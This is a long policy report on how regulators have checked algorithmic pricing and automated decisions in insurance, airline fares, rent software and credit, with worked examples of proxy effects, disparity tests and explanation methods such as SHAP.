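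Insurers could also keep the price down and sell less cover, and the evidence on whether they did is mixed. Average claim payments stayed stable, and limits on home cover rose for longer-standing customers, but the compulsory excess on motor policies, the part of each claim that the customer must pay, also rose. Chan and colleagues found no drop in the share of policies that included features such as windscreen cover, but they cite a price comparison site's figures showing that the number of basic "essentials" car policies almost tripled after the ban. Fairer Finance, which rates British financial products, called it "strange" that the FCA had distanced itself from the idea that its rule sped up this reduction in cover. Households short of money may also have wanted cheaper policies, and a quarter of the firms in the FCA's sample didn't sell essentials policies before 2024, so its data can't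 show whether the rule contributed.

The costs are known only roughly, because only nine home insurers and six motor insurers answered the voluntary question about them, and those with high costs may have been keener to reply. Small firms reported spending an average of £5 million to comply at first and £0.8 million a year since, while large firms reported £6.3 million and £1.2 million. The study also doesn't show who gained. Loyal customers included both vulnerable people who struggled to shop around and wealthy people who didn't bother, and some who lost the cheap introductory deals may have been poor.

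### State bans on price optimization

Several US states tried to stop a similar practice, price optimization, by banning the reason for a price. Maryland's insurance regulator warned companies in 2014 that the practice violated the rate standard, and states including California, Ohio and Florida issued similar notices in 2015. Their argument follows from the traditional meaning of "unfair." A driver's reluctance to shop around doesn't raise the expected cost of her claims, so an insurer that charges her more for it is charging different prices to people with the same expected cost.

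These bans cover some conduct that Britain's does not. A British insurer can charge a higher margin to a type of customer who seems unlikely to compare prices, as long as it charges new and renewing customers of that type the same. Under the American bans, even a new customer could object to that higher margin.

But the bans are much harder to enforce, because a rating plan doesn't show why an insurer chose a factor higher than its cost data support. A state that lacks the data to check insurers' modeling can't easily tell whether its ban lowered anyone's premium.

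### Europe removes sex from the formula

The European Union banned an input, the customer's sex. According to Mabbett's *What is the point of banning discrimination on grounds of sex*, the European Commission proposed a ban on sex-based insurance prices in 2003 and then dropped it. A compromise then let insurers keep using sex if they published statistics showing that premium differences matched differences in risk, which is close to the American standard. Almost all member states used this option for products such as car insurance (Oxera 2018). Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the compromise, and the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in March 2011. Insurers had to stop using sex in prices from December 21, 2012.

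Prices for young women rose quickly. The comparison site Uswitch (2013) reported that average British car premiums for women aged 17 and 18 rose 50 percent, from £1,307 to £1,965. Premiums rose 7 percent for women aged 22 to 25 and 8 percent for women of all ages. Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (2013) gives an increase of £231 for women aged 17 to 19. Both sources compare averages from around the time of the ban, so other changes in the market may explain part of the increases. But British insurers had predicted that young women and old men would pay more and that young men and old women would pay less, and Uswitch's figures do show a 4 percent fall for women over 70.

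A regulator can check compliance with the ban by reading the list of variables in the formula. The ban changed prices by no longer letting them match each person's expected cost. A young woman used to pay less than a young man because women of her age made cheaper claims, and now her premium helps to pay for his claims. The ban fails if the goal is for premiums to follow risk closely, but the court's objection was to judging people by their sex at all.

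Yet men aged 17 and 18 still paid the most after the ban. Some of the remaining difference could come from the cars they drove, and some from other variables standing in for sex. A simplified example shows how the second effect arises. Suppose an insurer charges every driver €1 per kilowatt of engine power and charges men an extra €100. Men's engines average 80 kilowatts and women's 60, so men pay €120 more than women on average. If the insurer dropped the €100 and changed nothing else, the gap would fall to €20.

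But an insurer would normally refit the whole formula without sex, and the charge for engine power would then absorb part of the effect of sex. With equal numbers of men and women, and a standard deviation in engine power of 30 kilowatts within each sex, that charge would rise from €1.00 to €1.50 per kilowatt. The gap would be €30, of which €10 comes from using engine power as a proxy for sex. A woman with a powerful car would pay extra because such cars are more common among men.

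Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, made this comparison for about 37,700 single-driver policies that a German car insurer had in 2011. To remove proxy effects, they fitted a formula that included sex, so that the other variables kept only their own effects. They then calculated everyone's premium using the same average value for sex. For most ages, dropping sex from the formula gave nearly the same result. For young and old drivers, it left significant proxy effects, which were strongest for young women. At ages 21 to 25, men's engines averaged 78 kilowatts and women's 59.

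Those data come from before the ban, so they show what could happen rather than what insurers did. But insurers have little reason to remove proxy effects, because a formula that keeps them predicts better and EU guidelines allow variables correlated with sex if they are also genuine risk factors. An insurer that did want to remove these effects would need to ask customers their sex, which it may no longer use to set prices.

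### The FTC looks for proxies in credit-based scores

In the United States, a similar argument concerned insurance scores based on credit records. By 2007 all major car insurers used these scores in some way, and critics suspected that they acted as a proxy for race. Congress had told the FTC in 2003 to investigate this and to find out whether another kind of score could predict claims equally well with smaller differences between groups.

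The FTC assembled data on 1.4 million policies from five insurers, which together had 27 percent of the car insurance market, and used Social Security records to identify customers' race. The same insurers had earlier supplied the policy data for an industry-funded study. The scores predicted claims. When the FTC controlled for age, driving history and other standard factors, it found that the insurers paid 1.7 times as much in property-damage claims for the lowest-scoring tenth of customers as for the highest-scoring tenth. It also found that lower scores went with higher claims in a separate industry database. But the scores are poor at identifying which individuals will make claims, since even the lowest-scoring tenth made only 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars.

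To measure the effect on each group, the FTC predicted everybody's claims with and without the scores.

| | African American | Hispanic | Non-Hispanic White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the group's median score among all customers (100 is best) | 23 | 32 | 54 | 52 |
| Change in predicted claims from using scores | +10% | +4.2% | −1.6% | −4.9% |
| The same, after removing the proxy effect | +8.9% | +3.5% | −1.4% | −4.8% |

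Before calculating the last row, the FTC checked whether scores predicted claims among people of the same race, and found that they did, so the scores could not be working only as a proxy for race. It then used much the same method as the German study, estimating the effect of scores in a model that included race, ethnicity and neighborhood income, then ignoring those three variables when predicting claims. For African Americans, this removed 1.1 percentage points of the 10 percent increase. Other ordinary variables, such as how long a customer had been with the insurer, had proportionally similar proxy effects.

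Even without the small proxy effect, scores would raise predicted claims for African Americans by 8.9 percent, so most of the increase comes from a relationship between scores and claims that also exists within each racial group. That relationship is enough to justify the scores under the traditional rate standard, but the next step under a disparate-impact rule would be to look for a less discriminatory alternative.

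The FTC tried to build a credit score that narrowed racial differences while still predicting claims effectively. It started with 180 credit variables and, without considering race, built a score from the 15 that best predicted claims. It then tried controlling for race, ethnicity and income while choosing the variables, using only non-Hispanic White customers to build the score, and giving less weight to variables that differed greatly between groups. None of these attempts succeeded, and the FTC concluded that no such score was readily available, though one might exist. Some lenders now search through thousands of candidate models, and a search on that scale might have found one.

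Consumer groups rejected the study. In ConsumerAffairs' *Consumers Dispute FTC Report on Insurance Credit Scoring* (2007), Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice calls it "simply advocacy for insurers." The groups argued that nobody had shown a meaningful connection between credit and driving, and that if none were required, insurers could base premiums on hair color. The FTC had found a strong correlation but agreed that there wasn't enough evidence to explain it. The disagreement is about whether a factor must do more than predict claims. The traditional test doesn't require more, so it would allow hair color if hair color predicted claims.

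The study was a report to Congress, so no insurer had to change a score because of it. Hawaii had already banned the use of credit information in car insurance by statute, and California and Massachusetts had effectively done so when reviewing rates. One fear was that insurers would avoid risky customers if they couldn't charge them more. The FTC compared the share of drivers in state-run programs for people whom private insurers turn down. The share was higher in states without credit scores, but it had been higher there before scores existed, and it followed almost the same path in both groups. This is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the bans made car insurance harder to get.

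### Colorado's disparity test

Colorado went beyond the traditional standard in 2021. Its law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models built on such data, in a way that burdens a protected group disproportionately and by more than the link with losses and costs can justify. To apply the law, the state's insurance regulator had to decide how to measure the burden. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, released in 2023, sets out a test for life insurers that use data such as credit scores, shopping habits or home ownership:

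1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race from first name, surname and address, using four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and White.
2. It fits a logistic regression to its approvals and refusals. It may control for the type of policy, the amount insured, age, sex and tobacco use.
3. If a group's approval rate differs from that of White applicants with a p-value below 0.05, the insurer checks the size of the gap. A gap of less than 5 percentage points ends the test. A larger one leads to step 5.
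4. For policies it has sold, the insurer fits a linear regression to the premium per $1,000 of cover, with the same permitted controls. If a group's premium differs significantly from that of White customers and is at least 5 percent above the average for all policies, this also leads to step 5.
5. The insurer fits two more regressions containing every variable it uses, one with estimated race and one without. If the coefficient on any outside variable differs between the two, the regulation would treat that variable, and any model that uses it, as unfairly discriminatory. The insurer must then correct the problem immediately.

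The early steps are sometimes lenient. If an insurer refuses 5 percent of White applicants and 9 percent of Black applicants, the test ends because the gap is 4 points, even though Black applicants are almost twice as likely to be refused. The result of the premium test also depends on a group's size, because the average for all policies includes that group. If Hispanic customers hold 40 percent of an insurer's policies and pay $1.08 per $1,000 of cover, while everyone else pays $1.00, the overall average is $1.032. The insurer passes because Hispanic customers pay 4.7 percent more than average, although they pay 8 percent more than other customers.

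An insurer that reached step 5, the last step, would almost certainly fail, because adding a variable to a regression almost always changes the other coefficients at least slightly and the draft allows no margin for this. An insurer's result would therefore depend mainly on whether it had crossed a threshold earlier. The draft also ignores the direction of the change. When the FTC added race, ethnicity and income to its model of property-damage claims, the estimated effect of a very low credit score grew, the opposite of a proxy effect. That score would still fail if Colorado applied the draft's wording to car insurance.

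Colorado never put the test into force. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the state still had no testing rule on June 10, 2026, nearly five years after the law passed. On that day it reissued a bulletin excusing life, car and health insurers from describing such tests in their annual reports until the state adopts a testing rule.

In the meantime, insurers must follow governance rules. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* has applied to life insurers since November 2023 and to car and health insurers since October 2025. An insurer's board must oversee its use of outside data and models. The company must keep an up-to-date inventory of them, monitor how well they perform and explain how it chooses vendors. Each year it must send the state a report of no more than ten pages, signed by an officer. Insurers must also document the results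 of the state's tests for unfair discrimination, but there are no such tests yet. Examiners can therefore find out who is responsible for a model, but they may not learn how many people of each race it turns down.

### Newer proposals

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) is also focusing on governance. Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement lists questions that examiners can ask about an insurer's AI systems, such as their purpose, data sources and training data. Twelve states, including California, Colorado, Connecticut and Florida, have piloted it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) notes that the supplement is neither a rating system nor a new law. Some states used it in scheduled examinations, and others sent it as a separate questionnaire. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported in September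 2026 that the commissioners were widening the pilot. The answers may help examiners decide which models to audit for outcomes, but they do not measure premiums or refusals.

California is at an earlier stage. Its regulator has asked insurers to describe their AI systems, governance and vendors by December 30, and will use the answers to decide whether it needs new safeguards (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026).

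Connecticut may go further. Its 2024 guidance, which replaced an earlier notice about insurers' use of big data (Day Pitney, *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin*, 2024), dealt with governance and required an annual certification that the commissioners' model did not. In December 2026 the state proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026). Whether this becomes an outcome rule depends on what insurers have to test. A company could confirm every month that its model still predicts claims accurately without discovering that it refuses one group far more often than another. The proposal would also require a way to halt unauthorized actions by an AI system, which a comparison of premiums would not detect.

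## What have regulators been able to police in airline fares and similar pricing?

An insurance regulator can reject a premium as excessive, but no US official has had that power over domestic air fares since the early 1980s. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to approve fares and routes, closed at the end of 1984. The Department of Transportation (DOT) took over its remaining duties, which include stopping airlines from deceiving customers or competing unfairly. The 1978 law also bars states from regulating fares.

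An airline may therefore charge one passenger $140 and the next $220 without justifying the difference to anyone. Regulators have mostly policed how booking screens order flights, what information competitors exchange, and what prices advertisements show, rather than the fares themselves.

### Screens that favored the owning airline

In the late 1970s, airlines began supplying travel agents with computer reservation systems. An agent typed in a route and a date, and the screen listed flights from many airlines. United owned Apollo, and American owned Sabre. Together, the two systems handled about 70 percent of the domestic revenue that travel agents booked, according to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

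Airline reservation systems listed their owners' flights first, and busy travel agents tended to book from the top of the list. A 1983 analysis for United estimated that installing its Apollo system at a travel agency, rather than leaving the agency to a rival's system, raised United's revenue by 13 percent.

The Civil Aeronautics Board banned this display bias in rules that took effect in November 1984. The final version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airline Computer Reservations Systems* (2004), forbade systems to rank flights by any factor "directly or indirectly relating to carrier identity." A system could rank by features of the service, such as total travel time, if it applied the same criteria to every airline and every market. At anyone's request, it also had to disclose its current criteria, their weights, and the specifications its programmers had used to build the algorithm.

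A competitor could use that information to check the screen. Suppose the published criteria score each flight by its travel time in minutes, plus 90 for a connection, and the lowest score is listed first. A 300-minute nonstop flight scores 300, and a 330-minute connecting trip scores 420. If the screen lists the owner's connecting trip above the nonstop flight, the ranking violates the published rule. Few regulators of automated decisions have had such an easy test, which was possible because someone had written down the whole decision rule.

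The word "indirectly" covered proxies for an airline's identity. A system owned by an airline with its hub in Dallas could favor connections through Dallas without naming the airline. The rules therefore required systems to choose connecting cities by neutral criteria and let every other airline request up to five cities of its own choosing. Each system also had to offer a display that did not favor connections on a single airline over connections between two airlines.

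The ban curbed display bias, which both the DOT and the Justice Department found had been "virtually eliminated," according to GAO's *Computer Reservation Systems* (1992). But the airlines that owned reservation systems kept their advantage in bookings. In 1988 the DOT estimated that they still took in at least 9 percent more revenue than they would have without one.

The DOT didn't know exactly why, but it suspected the design of the systems. Some commands took fewer keystrokes for the owner's flights. If an agent left the airline code blank, the system sometimes defaulted to the owner. She could confirm a seat on the owner's plane instantly, while confirmation from another airline might take hours. The 1984 rules did not cover any of this.

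Nobody established how much of the owners' advantage the rules had removed. United assumed the rules had removed all of it, and consultants for 11 rival airlines assumed half. GAO found that both estimates rested on arbitrary adjustments to data from before the rules. Six years later, GAO complained that the effect of the rules was difficult to monitor because the DOT's last detailed data on the industry were from 1986 and 1987.

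The rules also required each system to charge all airlines the same booking fee. As a side effect, some airlines' fees more than tripled because United and American complied by setting high uniform fees, although other airlines paid less than before.

By 2004 the US airlines had sold their stakes in the reservations systems and were selling more tickets on their own websites. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) let most of the rules expire that January, since the main reason for them had been airline ownership. The DOT kept the ban on display bias until July 31 because it thought the systems might well start biasing their displays if the ban ended at once. Even a system with no airline owner could sell the top of the screen to the highest bidder. The DOT extended the ban to give the industry time to prepare, and did not predict that the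 problem would disappear.

A weaker rule followed in 2016 and was still in force in July 2026. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016) covers online flight searches as well as travel agents' systems. A site may favor an airline if it puts a notice at the top of each results page that the flights are not in neutral order. The flights that best match the user's criteria, such as the lowest fare, must still rank above the others. But a site no longer has to disclose its weights, so an outsider who suspects undisclosed bias has to infer it from the results.

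### Fares that competitors can read

Airlines send their fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATPCO), which passes them on to reservation systems and other airlines. In 1992 the Justice Department sued ATPCO and eight airlines, alleging that they had used this channel to negotiate prices. For example, an airline could post a $40 increase that would begin in two weeks, and go ahead only if its rivals posted the same increase. Otherwise it could withdraw the increase before any passenger had paid the higher fare. The airlines could also attach codes and expiry dates to fares, which the government said they used to link an increase on one route to a concession on another.

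The last of the defendants settled in 1994. With limited exceptions, the airlines agreed to stop announcing increases in advance and to stop using the codes and dates as signals. They could still charge what they liked. In *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (2010), Amalia Miller found that fares fell during the investigation and rose again after the settlement. One reading is that the airlines were cautious while under investigation, then found they could reach similar prices without the banned signals.

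Rent-setting software raised a related problem, but without anyone needing to send a signal. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging that the software used competing landlords' private lease data and so helped them raise rents together.

RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars its software from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also redesign features that discouraged landlords from cutting rents, and a court-appointed monitor checks its compliance.

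Most of these terms restrict inputs. The monitor can check the age and source of the data without being able to explain any recommendation, which makes the settlement practical to enforce. But the settlement sets no limit on rents. If landlords in a city can all predict each other's behavior from public listings, the software could comply and still recommend high rents.

Airlines now face a similar accusation. In November 2026 two ticket buyers sued in Seattle, claiming that Delta, United, American, Alaska, JetBlue and Southwest had kept fares high by sharing proprietary dynamic-pricing data through a revamped ATPCO hub (Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange*). ch-aviation's *US airlines face two fare-fixing class actions* reports a second suit and lists 3Victors, an ATPCO subsidiary, among the defendants. A lawyer for the plaintiffs estimates that passengers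 may be overpaying by 10 to 20% (MyNorthwest's *‘We’re estimating between 10 and 20%’*, 2026).

No court has tested the estimate. The plaintiffs will need to show more than fares that move together, because airlines with the same fuel costs and holiday demand would raise prices at the same time without sharing anything.

### The price in the advertisement

The DOT adopted a full-fare rule in 2011 and has enforced it since 2012. Any advertised fare must be the full amount the passenger has to pay, including taxes and mandatory fees. If a ticket costs $200 plus $45 in taxes, the advertisement must give the price as $245. It may list the $45 separately, but only in smaller type.

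This rule seems to have affected what people paid, although it doesn't regulate fares. In *Hidden Baggage*, Bradley and Feldman (2020) compared itineraries with higher and lower taxes before and after enforcement began. On the more heavily taxed itineraries, passengers bore less of the tax after enforcement, and both demand and airlines' ticket revenue fell. Travelers had apparently given too little attention to taxes that appeared late in the booking, so airlines had to absorb more of the tax once the advertised price included it.

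In July 2026 the Department of Transportation (2026) proposed to weaken the rule. An airline would still have to show the $245, but it could print the $200 and the $45 just as large. The DOT argues that rules about type size raise First Amendment problems, and that a 1970 tax law requires only that the total be at least as prominent as its parts. It is also considering repealing the full-fare rule. The tax law would remain, but it doesn't cover fees that airlines impose themselves, and its maximum penalty is $100 per violation.

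The main airline associations want the DOT to drop the requirement to include taxes in advertised fares. They argue that the requirement hides how much of the fare goes to the government, and that a 2025 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule lets hotels and event venues leave government charges out of their advertised prices. Five public-interest groups replied that travelers can't compare fares without seeing the total. Bradley and Feldman's results support the groups by suggesting that travelers respond differently when the price includes taxes. If the DOT repealed the rule, states could not replace it.

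### Are fares becoming personal?

All of these rules assume that an airline offers the same fare to everyone who searches for a given flight at a given moment. Delta's use of AI has made people doubt that. In July 2025 its president told investors that AI was setting prices on 3 percent of its network. Delta planned to reach 20 percent of its domestic network by the end of the year, using software from Fetcherr.

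Three senators asked whether Delta would charge each traveler as much as they could bear. Delta replied that it had never used, tested or planned any fare that "targets customers with individualized prices based on personal data." It said that it gives Fetcherr no personal information and files its fares publicly through ATPCO several times a day, and that customers can compare prices without signing in.

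Six technologists, most of them former federal officials, examined this denial in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) and pointed out that Delta had not defined "personal data." A company might apply the term only to names and email addresses, and leave out device types, purchase histories or even frequent-flyer numbers. It could also charge people different prices without using personal data at all, for instance by basing prices on the time, the approximate location and the brand of phone.

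The technologists also quoted Delta's president, who had earlier told investors that there would be a price "to you, the individual." A newer industry standard makes this technically possible on travel sites too, because a search request can include the traveler's frequent-flyer number and the airline can reply with a customized offer. None of this shows that Delta charges personal fares, but public filing is weaker evidence against them than Delta's letter suggests, because an airline could file a fare that is in principle available to everyone and still show different people different offers.

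In August 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised to investigate any airline that priced seats according to "how much you make or don't make or who you are." But he accepted Delta's denial, saying "I'll take them at face value" (Shepardson (2025), in *US criticizes use of AI to personalize airline ticket prices, would investigate*).

The issue returned in April 2026, when a customer complained online that JetBlue's fare for a trip to a funeral had gone up by $230 in a day. JetBlue advised clearing cookies or using a private browser window, which would make sense only if the fare depended on the customer's browsing. It then deleted the post and said its representative had made a mistake. The National Consumers League (2026) and six other groups asked the DOT to require the largest airlines to report how often they change fares, what data they use, and whether any changes apply to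 individual customers. In August the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee sent questions to eight airlines (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, 2026).

On October 28, the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies, including Delta, United and JetBlue, to hand over information about personalized pricing. The FTC asked what tools and data are behind such prices, whether the inputs vary by individual or by group, and how they affect prices and revenue, according to Airways Magazine's *FTC Demands Pricing Data From Delta, United and JetBlue*. Most of the questions cover the period since January 2023. The companies have 45 days from receiving the order to respond, so the answers are due around mid-December.

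In an earlier study, begun in 2024, the FTC questioned eight firms that sell pricing tools and advice. It gathered information on what the tools could do, but now says it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" because the firms were middlemen that did not set the final prices (Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*).

Delta and JetBlue again denied using personal data to set individual fares, and JetBlue said all customers have access to the same fares (Durbin (2026), in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal*). The FTC issued its orders to Delta and other companies as part of a study, without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

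Even if the FTC finds personalized fares, it may not be able to do much about them. In August it proposed a policy under which a company that secretly uses personal data to set someone's price may be breaking the law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reads the policy as leaving ordinary pricing by supply and demand alone. The FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, acknowledged that the agency can't ban personalized pricing in all circumstances. Federal law also exempts airlines from the FTC's general ban on unfair and deceptive practices and leaves that enforcement to the DOT, so the FTC may have to rely on the DOT to act on any evidence it finds.

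### The airlines' case for varying the price

Airlines argue, plausibly, that changing fares fill planes and let some people fly for less. Suppose a flight with 100 seats costs $20,000 to operate, and 40 business travelers would pay $400 while 80 vacationers would pay $150. At a single fare of $400, the airline sells 40 seats and takes in $16,000. At a single fare of $150, it fills the plane but takes in only $15,000. With both fares, it sells 40 seats at $400 and 60 at $150, and takes in $25,000. The flight covers its cost only if fares differ, so the airline would not operate it under a rule requiring one price.

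Belobaba's test at Western Airlines is some evidence for this, since managing seats by formula brought more passengers and lower average fares. Delta says its AI recommends both raising and lowering fares, but its letter gives no figures for how often fares go up or down.

The argument is weaker for personal fares. In the example, the airline separates the two groups with conditions such as advance purchase, which anyone can choose to meet. If 30 of the 60 vacationers on board would have paid $200, and the airline could identify them from their data, it would collect another $1,500 without carrying any more passengers. On a half-empty flight, personal data might instead help the airline offer $100 to someone who wouldn't pay $150. A regulator could find out which happens more often only with data on the prices people were offered.

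### What outside testers have found

Anyone can collect such prices by having several shoppers look up the same thing at the same time. Consumer Reports (2026) did this with Uber and Lyft. On 30 virtual routes, the median gap between the highest and lowest price for the same ride was 42.4 percent, and on several the highest price was more than double the lowest. Testers also bought the same rides at the same time in Portland.

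These gaps are large, but personal data may not be the cause. A company might be testing prices on customers at random, or one shopper might have received a promotion. The gap between the highest and lowest quote also tends to grow with the number of shoppers, even if the pricing stays the same, so it is a poor way to compare companies or studies.

An earlier test of the grocery service Instacart shows that this kind of audit can still be effective. In a study published in December 2025, 437 volunteers for Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative put identical groceries in their online baskets. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23 percent above the lowest. Instacart said the differences came from randomized tests, not personal data, and ended the tests later that month. The auditors never learned how Instacart set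 its prices, but they changed its behavior faster than any of the airline rules had changed the airlines' behavior, although bad publicity probably mattered more than the law.

Air fares are harder to test. In *Crying Wolf?* (2014), Vissers, Nikiforakis and colleagues report a three-week experiment in which they searched for airline tickets while posing as different kinds of customer. They found no evidence of systematic price discrimination, but some airlines' fares changed so often that it was hard to tell what caused any particular difference. The experiment took place more than a decade before Delta's pilot, so it doesn't show whether airlines personalize fares now.

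### Telling a personal fare from a busy flight

If a fare rises from $140 to $220 between two searches, the traveler can't tell whether the airline recognized her or whether someone else bought the last cheap seat. A regulator could find out by having two test customers request the same flight at the same instant. The requests would have to match in everything that legitimately affects the fare, including the number of passengers, since a search for two seats will skip a fare class with only one left.

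Even then, some pairs would differ by accident, perhaps because a seat sold between the two requests or one site was showing an old price. To measure how often that happens, the regulator also needs pairs of customers with identical profiles. Suppose prices differ in 6 percent of 1,000 identical pairs, and in 14 percent of 1,000 pairs in which one customer has a history of expensive bookings. The difference has a z-score of about 6, far too large to be chance. The regulator should use many accounts of each type, because the airline may have put any one account in a random price test.

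This design would miss one kind of pricing that troubles the National Consumers League and its allies. Some airlines might count page visits or search times as signs of demand for a flight, without recording who made them. On a quiet route, the only person searching might be a woman planning a trip to a funeral. If her searches raise the forecast, the fare goes up for everybody, so two test customers would see the same higher price, even though she is the only one who pays it. To detect this, a regulator would have to choose flights at random, search repeatedly for some of them, leave the others alone, and compare how the fares move.

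An investigator with access to the airline's systems could get a more direct answer by rerunning a real search and changing only the information about the traveler. If the fare changed, it depended on that information. To check the effect of earlier searches, she would also remove them from the data and recompute the forecast. The airline would need to have kept its records from the time of the original search, including the full search request. The consumer groups also asked for a count of how often fares change, but that could not replace these records.

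## What do complaints and individual explanations bring to light?

A passenger who complains about a fare, as the JetBlue customer did, sees only her own price, and a rejected borrower sees only her own file. This limits what complaints can reveal about a decision rule.

Suppose 1,000 equally creditworthy people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and the lender refuses 100 from group A and 200 from group B. If the lender had treated group B like group A, it would still have refused 100 of the 200 people it refused in group B, so none of them can tell from her own refusal whether she was one of the extra 100. Counting complaints may not reveal the disparity either. If 5 percent of the people refused in group A complain but only 2 percent in group B do, perhaps because they expect less from complaining, the regulator receives five complaints from A and four from B.

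A wrong fact is much easier to spot. ProPublica (2026) describes Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose credit report listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. Her credit score fell by about 85 points. She could see that the entry was wrong without knowing how the score worked or how anyone else had fared.

### What a refused applicant learns

Two US laws require notices that can help someone discover such an error. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, partly to protect applicants against discrimination. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires companies to tell people when negative information in a credit report counted against them, including in decisions about insurance and jobs. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, the person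 then has 60 days to ask for details. They can get a free copy of the report and dispute anything inaccurate.

The reasons a lender gives can be brief. The CFPB's official commentary requires a lender to disclose the principal reasons, and states that disclosing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

In 2022 the CFPB warned that a lender may break the law by using a model so complex that the lender can't explain why it refused someone (Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022)). A year later the agency added that lenders can't tick a reason on its sample form if that reason isn't the real one (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023)). The agency withdrew the 2022 warning in May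 2025 (CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the warning only interpreted the law, and Regulation B itself requires lenders to give specific reasons.

### How a complex model produces reasons

A lender with a boosted-tree model usually generates reasons with software that estimates how much each variable lowered the applicant's score compared with some reference. The software then groups related variables, so that five measures of card debt become one reason, and matches each group to a standard phrase, or reason code. The notice lists the phrases for the groups that lowered the score most.

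The first step has no single correct answer. The table shows an invented model's scores for files with different combinations of three faults. The lender approves applicants who score at least 630, so it refuses one who has all three faults and scores 560.

| Faults in the file | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 720 |
| Missed payment | 660 |
| Short history | 670 |
| High balances | 710 |
| Missed payment and short history | 630 |
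| Missed payment and high balances | 625 |
| Short history and high balances | 610 |
| All three | 560 |

One method adds each fault separately to a clean file. A missed payment lowers the score the most, by 60 points, so it becomes the main reason.

Another method, called a counterfactual explanation, identifies what would reverse the decision. If the applicant had low balances, her score would be 630 and she would get the loan. Removing either of the other faults alone would leave her below 630, so high balances become the main reason, even though they barely matter in an otherwise clean file.

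A third method, SHAP, is popular for complex models. It adds the faults one at a time in each of the six possible orders and averages the points lost when each fault is added. A short history lowers the score by 50 points if it is added first, 30 if it follows only the missed payment, 100 if it follows only high balances, and 65 if it is added last. Its average is 60 points, compared with 57.5 for the missed payment and 42.5 for high balances, so short history becomes the main reason.

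All three methods describe the model correctly, but they measure different things. This applicant's notice could list all three faults. When a model has dozens of variables, however, the choice of method can determine which four reasons the applicant receives. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation showed that the choice of reference also matters. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender may compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants.

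Some explanation methods add errors of their own. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the complex model's answers for slightly altered versions of the applicant's file. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* cites research showing that LIME and SHAP explanations can change materially after small changes in the data or the sampling.

Some groups may also get poor explanations more often than others. The same paper tests a model that adds a boosted-tree correction to a readable scorecard. In survey data from four East African countries, people with at most a primary education were 32 percentage points more likely than better-educated people to have the correction account for over 30 percent of their prediction. The model predicted who had a bank account, not who would repay a loan, so this result only suggests what a lender might find.

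### Do disputes correct credit reports?

A reason for a credit decision, such as "missed payment", is most useful to someone who never missed one, because it can alert them to an error in their credit report. In 2012 the FTC reported to Congress on how common such errors were. Its researchers helped 1,001 people check their reports from the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The FTC describes the sample as nationally representative of consumers with credit histories.

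Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, gave the results to a Senate subcommittee in 2013. Of the 1,001 participants, 262 disputed something that might matter to a lender, and 206 of them got at least one report changed. The changes affected the scores of 129 people, or 13 percent of the sample. About 5 percent of the sample moved into a better risk category, which would probably have made borrowing cheaper. Most score changes were small. According to the FTC, about one person in 20 had a score that changed by more than 25 points, and one in 250 had a score that changed by more than 100.

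The FTC treated any change after a dispute as confirmation of an error. This is convenient but imperfect, because a bureau might delete a correct entry that a lender failed to verify, or leave a wrong one in place. The participants also had trained help, so people checking alone would probably find fewer errors.

Sheppard's experience shows that a dispute can fail even with good evidence. The loan's account manager confirmed in a letter that she didn't owe the money. She disputed the debt twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, and all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. After she tried again, TransUnion sent a postcard saying it didn't believe the request came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

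Credit bureaus have little time for each case. ProPublica reports that in 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million entries. That is about 220,000 entries per worker, or nearly 900 per working day. TransUnion says it has since added staff but won't say how many.

### The federal complaint system

When someone complains to the CFPB, the agency forwards the complaint to the company, which normally has 15 days to reply but can take up to 60. The company also chooses the category that describes the outcome, such as "closed with explanation" or "closed with non-monetary relief" (for example, a corrected credit report). The CFPB checks samples of these responses but doesn't decide who is right.

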